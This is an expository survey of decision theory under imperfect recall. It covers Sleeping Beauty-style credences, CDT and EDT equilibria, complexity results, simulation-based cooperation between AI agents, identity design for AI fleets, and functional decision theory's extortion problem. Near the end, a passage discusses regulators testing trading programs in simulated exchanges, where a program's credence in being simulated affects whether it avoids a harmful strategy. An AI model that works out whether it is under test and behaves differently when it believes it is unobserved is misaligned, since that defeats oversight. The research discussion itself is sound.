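Will he still want to follow this plan when he is at an exit? He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he expects to make 5/3 visits to exits in total. A thirder's credence that he is at the first exit is therefore 1/(5/3) = 3/5. Under CDT he evaluates a single choice and assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit:

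Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Both acts are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. This is higher than the 4/3 he expected at the start because a thirder gives extra weight to trips that reach both exits, and those trips pay more. That figure is useful for comparing acts but not for predicting his earnings.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver would abandon his plan if he kept the credence of 3/5 but assumed that any new probability he picked would apply at both exits. He would then want to leave with probability 2/3. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that a driver at one exit decides only what to do at that exit. The reasoning that makes him abandon the plan combines a thirder's credence with EDT's view of choice, so it counts the second exit twice.

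### Two consistent pairings

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs CDT with generalized thirding and EDT with generalized double halving. These combinations avoid this double counting and generalize the ones that Briggs proved immune to Dutch books. Both belief rules start from the probabilities implied by the agent's own policy.

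- **Generalized thirding:** the credence in being at a particular decision point is the probability of reaching it, divided by the expected number of visits to its information set.
- **Generalized double halving:** the credence in a complete course of events is its prior probability, divided by the probability of reaching the information set at all. Courses of events that never reach it get 0.

Every trip passes at least one exit, so a double halver at an exit thinks each possible trip is as likely as before. This is the Halfer Rule applied to games, and it gives the same strange credence of 1/3 in the two-coin example. EDT compensates for this credence. Suppose that whenever Beauty sees Heads, she can bet at even odds that the coins match. She expects to win twice if both coins landed Heads and to lose once if only one did, so the bet is worth 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, which is correct for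 a fair bet.

The EDT in this pairing is narrower than the one Conitzer attacked in 2015, because the agent treats its choice as evidence only about decisions in the same information set. The White-Black-Grey case depends on a correlation between rooms that Beauty can tell apart, so it does not count against this version. But the restriction is part of the definition, and an evidentialist who expects to choose alike in both rooms may find it arbitrary.

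Tewolde and colleagues look for equilibria, which are policies that an agent has no reason to depart from in any information set if it expects to follow them. Every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium under EDT with double halving, and every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium under CDT with thirding, but neither converse is true.

Calculus links CDT to the ex ante optimum. Multiplying the value that a CDT thirder assigns to an act by the expected number of visits gives the rate at which the ex ante payoff rises as that act becomes more probable. For the driver, this rate is 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3 for both acts, so he gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one to the other. A CDT thirder is satisfied with any policy that small changes would not improve, even though that policy may be far from the best one.

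In Three Awakenings, for example, Beauty's best policy if she can randomize is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221. A CDT thirder who expects to follow this policy has no reason to change it. But always pressing Right is also an equilibrium, so CDT doesn't rule it out, even though it is worth only $100.

In a 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues describe a longer road where only the third exit has a nonzero payoff, which is 6. A driver who always takes the first exit gets nothing. Under CDT he still sees no point in continuing, because he expects to leave at the second exit, where he would also get 0. Under EDT he considers changing his behavior at every exit. He abandons his policy because continuing with probability 2/3 each time would get him 8/9 on average.

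An agent that follows EDT can also settle on the worse of two plans. Suppose it chooses Left or Right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns 2 for two Rights, 1 for two Lefts and 0 for a mismatch. The agent knows which of the two choices it is making, so they belong to different information sets. If it expects to choose Left at one, it does best to choose Left at the other, even if two Rights earned a million.

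### How hard the best policy is to find

A designer could avoid bad equilibria by computing the ex ante optimal policy and installing it. For a single agent with perfect recall, the computation time grows moderately with the size of the game. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every such game would also give fast methods for many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody knows one.

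One of the proofs in the 2023 paper turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and a solution must satisfy all of them. Chance picks one condition, and the agent sets its three variables one at a time. The agent sees only the current variable, not the condition it came from, so it has to treat that variable the same way in every condition. It can guarantee the full payoff only if it has solved the whole puzzle. An agent with a memory could adapt its answers to the condition it faced.

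Equilibria under CDT with thirding are easier to find. Standard methods that improve a policy in small steps can find one, and they find a rough approximation quickly. Finding one to very high precision is probably intractable in the worst case. Under EDT with double halving, a rough approximation is also quick to find if each decision has only a few options, but not in general. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard for both. These hardness results are about the hardest games of a given size, so they don't show that the games a designer meets in practice are hard.

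*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests this in practice on 61 problem instances, including some about privacy and about testing AI agents in simulation. Tewolde and coauthors compare algorithms that search for policies that no small change improves to first order. The best are regret matching algorithms, which favor actions that would have done better so far and need no tuning. They consistently beat the usual gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. Finding reasonable policies therefore takes much less computation, but algorithms of this type can still settle on a poor one.

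With several players, a game involving memory loss may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player would gain by changing theirs alone. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper will guard it. If she picks at random each time, her choices clash half the time, and she would do better by settling on one side. So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium. She could solve the problem by tossing one coin and using the result for both choices, but she would forget the result before the second choice.

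Even deciding whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium is harder than the NP-hard problems above, on standard assumptions. An equilibrium under EDT may also not exist, and deciding whether one does is about as hard. An equilibrium under CDT always exists, and finding one is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game without forgetting. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It is an advantage, but a small one if the agent finds a poor equilibrium, like that of the driver who always leaves at the first exit.

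### Believing that one may be the simulation

In all these games, the agent's choices are linked because the same agent, or an exact copy, makes them. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is instead linked to a predictor's forecast of it. But the predictor might work by simulating the agent, in which case an agent looking at the two boxes can't be sure it isn't the simulation. Scott Aaronson and others had suggested that this uncertainty could lead even a causal decision theorist to take only the closed box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out how generally this argument applies.

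Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 that it is the simulation, and cares about the money the real agent gets. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better on average by 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500. It is better at any credence above 1/1001.

With a less accurate predictor, the agent can be in the same position as Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On Tails it simulates the agent, and on Heads it fills the box at random, so its prediction is right 75% of the time. The agent faces the boxes once after Heads and twice after Tails. A thirder assigns a credence of 1/3 to being the simulation and a halfer assigns 1/4, and both take one box.

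Cooper and colleagues also want to cover cases in which nobody runs a simulation. The agent might then identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, as Oesterheld had suggested. They test whether this always leads to the ex ante optimal policy by considering Dorothea, who plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a memory-erasing drug and decides twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

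In one version, Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Theodora would behave this way if, at each waking, she simulated Dorothea three times, then did what the majority of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. On this model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence in being simulated is 6/7. The ex ante optimal policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is then an equilibrium under CDT. Never cooperating is also an equilibrium, as is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy ex ante.

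An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to go further:

- If the dependence is continuous, the agent can imagine more and more simulations that approximate it ever more closely. Some sequence of CDT equilibria then approaches the ex ante optimum, but odd choices of approximation can lead to many other policies.
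- If the dependence is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy it expects to follow. The ex ante optimal policy is then always an equilibrium.
- Generalized generalized thirding produces the same equilibria without any simulations. The agent gives more credence to being a part of the world that responds strongly to its policy.

The last method handles a version in which medication makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.1 + 0.8*p*). Dorothea's credence is 1/6 that she is Dorothea and 5/6 that she is Theodora at one of her two wakings. By cooperating, she loses 2 in the first case and gains 0.6 on average in the second. Her expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates.

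The approach fails when the dependence is discontinuous, as it would be if a predictor treated even the slightest randomization like a firm decision to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some such cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the ex ante optimal policy an equilibrium under CDT. Reasonable beliefs must give some credence to being an exact copy of the agent if one may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. Their positive results also require that the agent and everything that depends on it randomize independently at each decision.

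Although they don't let the credences depend on the payoffs, they chose these belief rules because the rules support good policies. "I may be a simulation" is an ordinary hypothesis if the predictor runs simulations, but Dorothea's credence of 5/6 in being her twin is much harder to defend as a belief about what is true. A designer might find it simpler to install the ex ante optimal policy directly.

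### Agents that watch each other in simulation

Simulation can also help dissimilar agents cooperate. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine two AI agents about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A device first simulates both agents playing and shows them the result. If the simulated agents have no such device, agents who see a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will react to their choice, so they defect.

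Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, so that they too watch a simulation before they act, and so on down. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. An agent can see how many simulations lie below it but not whether there are any above it. Its credence in being real is only 1%.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting alone gives the defector 4. An agent that defects gains 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. An agent with a 99% chance of being simulated therefore does better by cooperating. In this example, cooperation is stable whenever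 the chance of a further simulation is at least 1/3.

The game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last, and the chance of a further simulation serves as the discount factor, which measures how much players care about later rounds. Results about repeated games, including the folk theorem, therefore apply. If the chance of a further simulation is high enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. This includes unfair outcomes, such as one agent having to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations it sees is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

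An agent cooperates here because others may see what it does, so the argument doesn't depend on EDT, unlike the case for cooperation between copies that reason "if I cooperate, so will my twin". Thirders and double halvers also agree on the relevant credences, even if the agents must first consent to each simulation and so face the same question repeatedly without remembering it. But the number of simulations must be uncertain. If the agents know there will be exactly 100 levels, an agent that sees the maximum number below it knows it is real and defects. The agents one level down can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies all the way down.

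All of this also depends on the agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle in principle, since a program's view of the world is a stream of bits that someone else can reproduce. In practice, the difficulty depends on the task. They describe two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each give more to a charity if the other did too. Each sends a program to a trusted third party, who runs the nested simulations and donates up to $100,000 on behalf of each. The programs receive only a list of numbers and return a number, so they have nothing to check for signs of a simulation. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need to build a convincing replica of the bank.

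## Personal perspective and the boundaries of an AI agent

In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer suggests that the Sleeping Beauty problem may be impossible to settle without some insight into the metaphysics of time and the self, because Beauty's evidence on waking is so unusual. He has worked on two questions about identity, which he keeps separate. The first is why a particular perspective is the one that is present. The second is a design question about where one agent ends and another begins.

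Each person finds herself at a single viewpoint and can reasonably ask why it is this one, even if people just exist at various times and places and nothing selects one of them. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that view, which can make the question look empty.

### Fonda and the display code

*A Puzzle about Further Facts* (Conitzer, 2018) approaches this question through three cases about Fonda, who studied computer science. In Case A, she finds a monitor in a computer lab that shows a simulated world from the perspective of one of its inhabitants, Alpha. She watches long enough to work out the simulated laws of physics, then reasons that the computer must also be running code, beyond those laws and the initial conditions, that controls the display. A programmer could change that code so that red things look blue, or so that the monitor shows another inhabitant's view or nothing at all,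 without changing the simulation. So there are further facts about the simulated universe, meaning facts that its physical laws and initial conditions do not fix.

In Case B, Fonda puts on a virtual reality headset that shows Alpha's perspective. She becomes so absorbed that she forgets the outside world, who she is and even what color grass is. She reasons, as before, that the sky could have appeared to her in the color of the ground, and that another perspective could have appeared to her instead of this one. In Case C, she walks outside without ever entering a lab and has the same thoughts about our own universe.

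Her thoughts match two old philosophical ideas. One is the inverted spectrum, the possibility that colors might have looked different to a person although everything physical was the same. The other is that a person could have been someone else. Conitzer asks when Fonda's *reasoning* is sound, which is a separate matter from whether her conclusion is true, since a bad proof can have a true conclusion. There are four possible verdicts:

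- Her reasoning fails even at the monitor.
- It is sound at the monitor but not in the headset.
- It is sound in the headset but not in ordinary life.
- It is sound in ordinary life.

Conitzer has little new to say about the last verdict, so he asks what someone who rejects it should think. He quickly dismisses the idea that Fonda goes wrong in her reasoning about the monitor. The relevant physics is that of the simulated world, which doesn't include the monitor, her eyes or her brain, so it doesn't help to object that what she sees depends on these physical things. If things outside a universe could count as part of its physics, so could souls outside ours, and nothing would ever count against physicalism.

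Conitzer finds it most appealing to say that Fonda's reasoning is sound when she views the simulation on a monitor but fails when she is in the headset. At the monitor, she knows that her experience of the simulated sky depends on things outside the simulation. In the headset she has forgotten this, and for all she knows, the sky's appearance is fundamentally a physical property of the world around her. If she remembered only that she was in a simulation, she could again soundly conclude that the colors might have been different.

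Fonda's question about identity needs a different answer from her question about color. She can suppose that the laws of her world tie a certain wavelength to the look of blue, but it is harder to suppose that they single out Alpha, because they apply equally to all the inhabitants. The physicalist can say instead that, as far as Fonda can tell, she *is* Alpha, and there is no mystery about why Alpha's perspective appears to Alpha. But Fonda is in fact somebody else, and a small change to the code would have shown her another inhabitant's perspective.

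### From the headset to ordinary life

Conitzer's preferred verdict depends on Fonda being able to know no more in ordinary life than in the headset. He considers several differences between the two situations and changes the headset case to remove each one. Fonda only watches, whereas we act, so he lets her control Alpha. She might notice that nothing in the simulated world could produce her thoughts and infer that there is a world outside, so he gives the inhabitants brains and has a scanner copy the activity of Fonda's brain into Alpha's. Some philosophers think a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of, such as its origin in her forgotten life, so he supposes that her brain has rewired itself from scratch. These changes seem to work, though they make the case increasingly extraordinary. Someone could object that the final version is impossible, but Conitzer sees no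 convincing reason to think so.

In the headset, an inverted spectrum is possible because a programmer could produce one. Conitzer concludes only that if we are no better able than Fonda to rule one out, we cannot be certain that the physical facts fix what our experiences are like. A physicalist can still say that we have no good reason to believe they don't.

Many physicalists could probably accept this, since they don't have to claim certainty. They could add that the headset case requires only a computer, a headset and a brain, all of which are physical in the outside world. Fonda's mistake would then be to think that the physics she has learned is all there is. The case is stronger evidence that we might be missing something than that the missing thing isn't physical.

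The argument also does not depend on whether Alpha is conscious, because Fonda reaches her conclusion from her own experience. Conitzer takes no stand on the question, so the paper gives no reason to think that simulated agents have experiences or that they lack them.

### A special person as well as a special time

Philosophers have a similar dispute about the present moment. A-theorists think that one time, the Now, is metaphysically special. B-theorists deny this and treat "now" much like "here", as a word that refers to the time when someone says it, just as "here" refers to the place. The philosopher Caspar Hare defends a parallel view about people, on which one person's experiences are present in a way that nobody else's are. In *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, Conitzer (2020) argues that A-theorists should side with Hare and hold that one person's experience at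 one time is special.

A-theorists often start by observing that a current experience seems present in an absolute sense, while yesterday's trip through airport security does not. Conitzer points out that David's breakfast in Australia isn't present in that sense either, even if he is eating it right now.

Another argument for the A-theory is based on the relief we express by saying "Thank goodness that's over!" after a headache. Conitzer tests it with the example of a friend, John, who is on a two-month retreat and out of contact. John always gets a headache around this time of year, and it lasts one or two days. We hope it will be short, but we don't seem to care whether he has it today or had it yesterday, though we care a great deal about this when the headache is our own. Conitzer also cites an experiment by Caruso and colleagues, who asked people how much pay would be fair for a task.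 People wanted more for a task they imagined doing in the future than for one they imagined having already done, but this difference disappeared when they imagined someone else doing it.

The personalized theory also avoids some standard objections. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, which makes it hard to see how a single Now could extend across the universe. The personalized theory avoids this problem because one person's present experience doesn't need to extend anywhere. The theory also makes better sense of time travel, because a traveler can look forward to seeing a dinosaur even though the meeting lies in the distant past.

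Conitzer leaves open both the personalized theory and a B-theory on which no person is special, and he expects many readers to take his argument as counting against the A-theory. That seems the more natural reaction, because everyone can argue in the same way that her own perspective is the special one, and if only one perspective is special, nearly everyone who argues this is wrong. Conitzer describes versions in which the special perspective moves from person to person, but he does not argue for any of them.

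This work has drawn few published responses. PhilArchive records three works that cite the Fonda paper, including one by Conitzer himself and one by the philosopher Christian List. In *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, List (2023) reaches a much stronger conclusion than Conitzer does. He argues that facts about conscious experience are first-personal, whereas physical facts are third-personal, meaning that an outside observer could describe them all. Because the third-personal facts do not fix the first-personal ones, he concludes that physicalism is false. The same argument would refute standard dualism, which adds non-physical facts to the world but still describes it in the third person. A physicalist is likely to reply that "I am in pain" reports an ordinary fact from a particular position, and that there are no separate first-personal facts to explain.

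List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, shows that four claims cannot all be true: that there are first-personal facts, that other people are conscious too, that reality does not consist of incompatible fragments, and that we all live in one world. Any three are consistent, so anyone who accepts first-personal facts must reject at least one of the other claims. List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, rejects the claim that we all live in one world and assigns each subject a first-personally centered world of its own. These worlds resemble the centered worlds that philosophers use for Sleeping Beauty, but List treats them as part of reality and not just as a way to describe beliefs.

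In the third work on the page, Jonah Goldwater argues that minds can be uploaded to computers only if they are abstract objects, in which case one person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Software already has instances in this sense, and its designers have to decide how many agents those instances make up.

### One car or a whole fleet

Conitzer's main example in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* is a fleet of self-driving cars. The manufacturer updates the software in all of them together, perhaps using data that some of them recorded, so it is awkward to say that each car contains a separate agent. But an owner may expect her own car to put her safety first and keep her location private. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argued in 2016 that people would be unlikely to buy cars that didn't favor their occupants. "Selfish" cars might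 therefore save more lives overall, by getting more people to adopt a safer technology.

Conitzer calls the problem of where to draw these lines identity design. The lines need not be the same for goals as for data, and a designer can draw them between cars or between periods in the life of one car. Conitzer illustrates the combinations in his slides:

| | Shared goals, separate data | Shared data, separate goals |
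|---|---|---|
| Between cars | All cars pursue one objective but exchange no data | Cars pool their data, but each acts for its owner |
| Over time | The objective stays the same, but a sale erases the data | The car keeps its data but acts for its current owner |

If the seller erases a car's memory before handing it to a new owner, Conitzer thinks we may regard the result as a new agent, even though the hardware and the program are the same. We could also describe it as one agent with imperfect recall, like Sleeping Beauty. If the goals stay the same, the choice of description makes little difference, because one policy is best for both periods. If the car instead serves each owner's interests in turn, the choice matters more, because the first owner's agent may have no reason to protect the second owner's.

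An example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows how much can depend on where the boundaries between agents lie. Two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is worse or 2 if the parts are equally good. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either could get 10 by dropping to 6, and then the other would do better by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld use this to show that a system can fail badly even if every agent in it has almost the right goal. A single agent that controlled both parts and maximized the sum of the two payoffs would choose 7 for each.

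A designer can also get better results by changing what each agent is responsible for. Conitzer and Catherine Moon considered two people who serve together on two committees. Even if the committees meet repeatedly, the two cannot sustain cooperation in either committee on its own, or across both if one person chairs both, but they can if each chairs one.

### Whether the theory of belief matters

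A designer who makes an agent forget things must also decide how it forms self-locating beliefs. Conitzer suggests that the choice of theory may not matter if the agent has the right decision theory. This suggestion draws on Briggs's result about causal thirders and evidential halfers, and Conitzer's own White-Black-Grey case shows its limits. It also applies only to beliefs that an agent uses to make choices. If an insurer asked a car's AI how likely it was that the driver was careful, a halfer and a thirder would still give different answers.

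One could go further and drop self-locating beliefs, looking directly for the policy that works best. Conitzer is reluctant to do this because in a complicated environment it can help enormously to work out the probabilities before deciding. Researchers already have good tools for both steps, such as Bayesian networks, though they would need to extend them to these beliefs.

### Functional decision theory and late extortion

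*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents functional decision theory (FDT), an attempt to replace both CDT and EDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, taking into account every instance of that procedure, including copies of the agent and a predictor's model of it. It therefore cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

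Conitzer thinks there is something right about this. If two cars of the same make meet on a road, each can count on the other to drive defensively if it does so itself, because they run the same algorithm. He also thinks FDT avoids his Dutch book against EDT, because FDT agents generally act as they would have committed to act in advance. A designer can make such commitments by writing the program.

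Conitzer objects that FDT goes much too far. Suppose an entity that can predict an agent perfectly gives it $100 if it believes the agent would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. An agent disposed to cause the disaster gets the money and never has to act. But suppose the agent learns of this arrangement only after the entity has decided not to pay. According to Conitzer, FDT says the agent should cause the disaster anyway. He calls this "all-too-late extortion" and considers it unacceptable. In a version in his slides, the agent destroys everything, at a cost of $1,000,000 to everyone, over a payment of $1,000.

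Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the best reply, although he is not discussing this case. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), he argues that the point of a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes impossible. If an agent would cause the disaster when unpaid, a perfect predictor knows this and pays. The unpaid agent in Conitzer's story is therefore only a hypothetical that the predictor considers, and what it would do determines whether the real agent is paid. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient."

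This is a good answer if the predictor never makes mistakes. If it instead misjudges each kind of agent 1% of the time, an agent that would cause the disaster expects 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89, while a harmless agent expects 0.01 × $100 = $1. FDT still favors the threat, but one such agent in a hundred goes unpaid and causes the disaster. A company that ran thousands of copies should expect this to happen. With the larger stakes in Conitzer's slides, FDT would stop favoring the threat once the error rate exceeded about 0.1%.

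Other defenders of FDT reply that the agent may itself be the predictor's simulation, as causal decision theorists can in Newcomb's problem. The LessWrong post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes a critic who answers that he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. A program may be unable to tell in this way whether it is the simulation.

Even so, an agent that reasons causally and might be a simulation has two equilibrium policies in the extortion case, refusing to cause the disaster and causing it. If it expects to refuse, then on finding itself unpaid it may think it equally likely to be real or simulated. Causing the disaster is then worth 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $1,000 = −$450, so it refuses. If it expects to cause the disaster, it knows that its real counterpart gets paid. Since it is unpaid, it must be the simulation, and it gains $100 by causing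 the disaster.

FDT remains controversial among philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his critical referee report on a rejected paper by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Conitzer hopes for an improved theory and would start with limited settings where researchers can state the problem precisely. In security, for example, agencies already use programs that compute the best randomized patrol schedule to commit to.

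### The FOCAL agenda

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* places these problems in a broader research agenda. In a December 2023 talk, Conitzer said that AI researchers' traditional notion of an agent is very anthropomorphic and doesn't make much sense. His lab, FOCAL, looks for ways to use the differences between AI systems and people to help those systems cooperate.

One difference is that programs can read each other's code. Suppose two people submit the same program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither person could gain by submitting something else. But even a trivial difference in the code would make both defect. Oesterheld's more robust program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated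 move.

The simulated program may then have to consider whether it is a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a trading strategy that benefits its user but harms the market and is hard for regulators to detect. The regulators could run copies of the trading programs in a simulated exchange and fine their owners real money. A program that can't tell the two exchanges apart may do better to avoid the strategy, depending partly on its credence that it is in the simulation.

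FOCAL's later papers on imperfect-recall games and recursive joint simulation develop parts of this agenda. Conitzer and Oesterheld also ask how agents could learn to cooperate with near-copies, since philosophers' work on decision theory offers little guidance on building a learning agent that follows EDT. Researchers have found that one common type of learning algorithm behaves more like CDT, while some other methods behave more like EDT.
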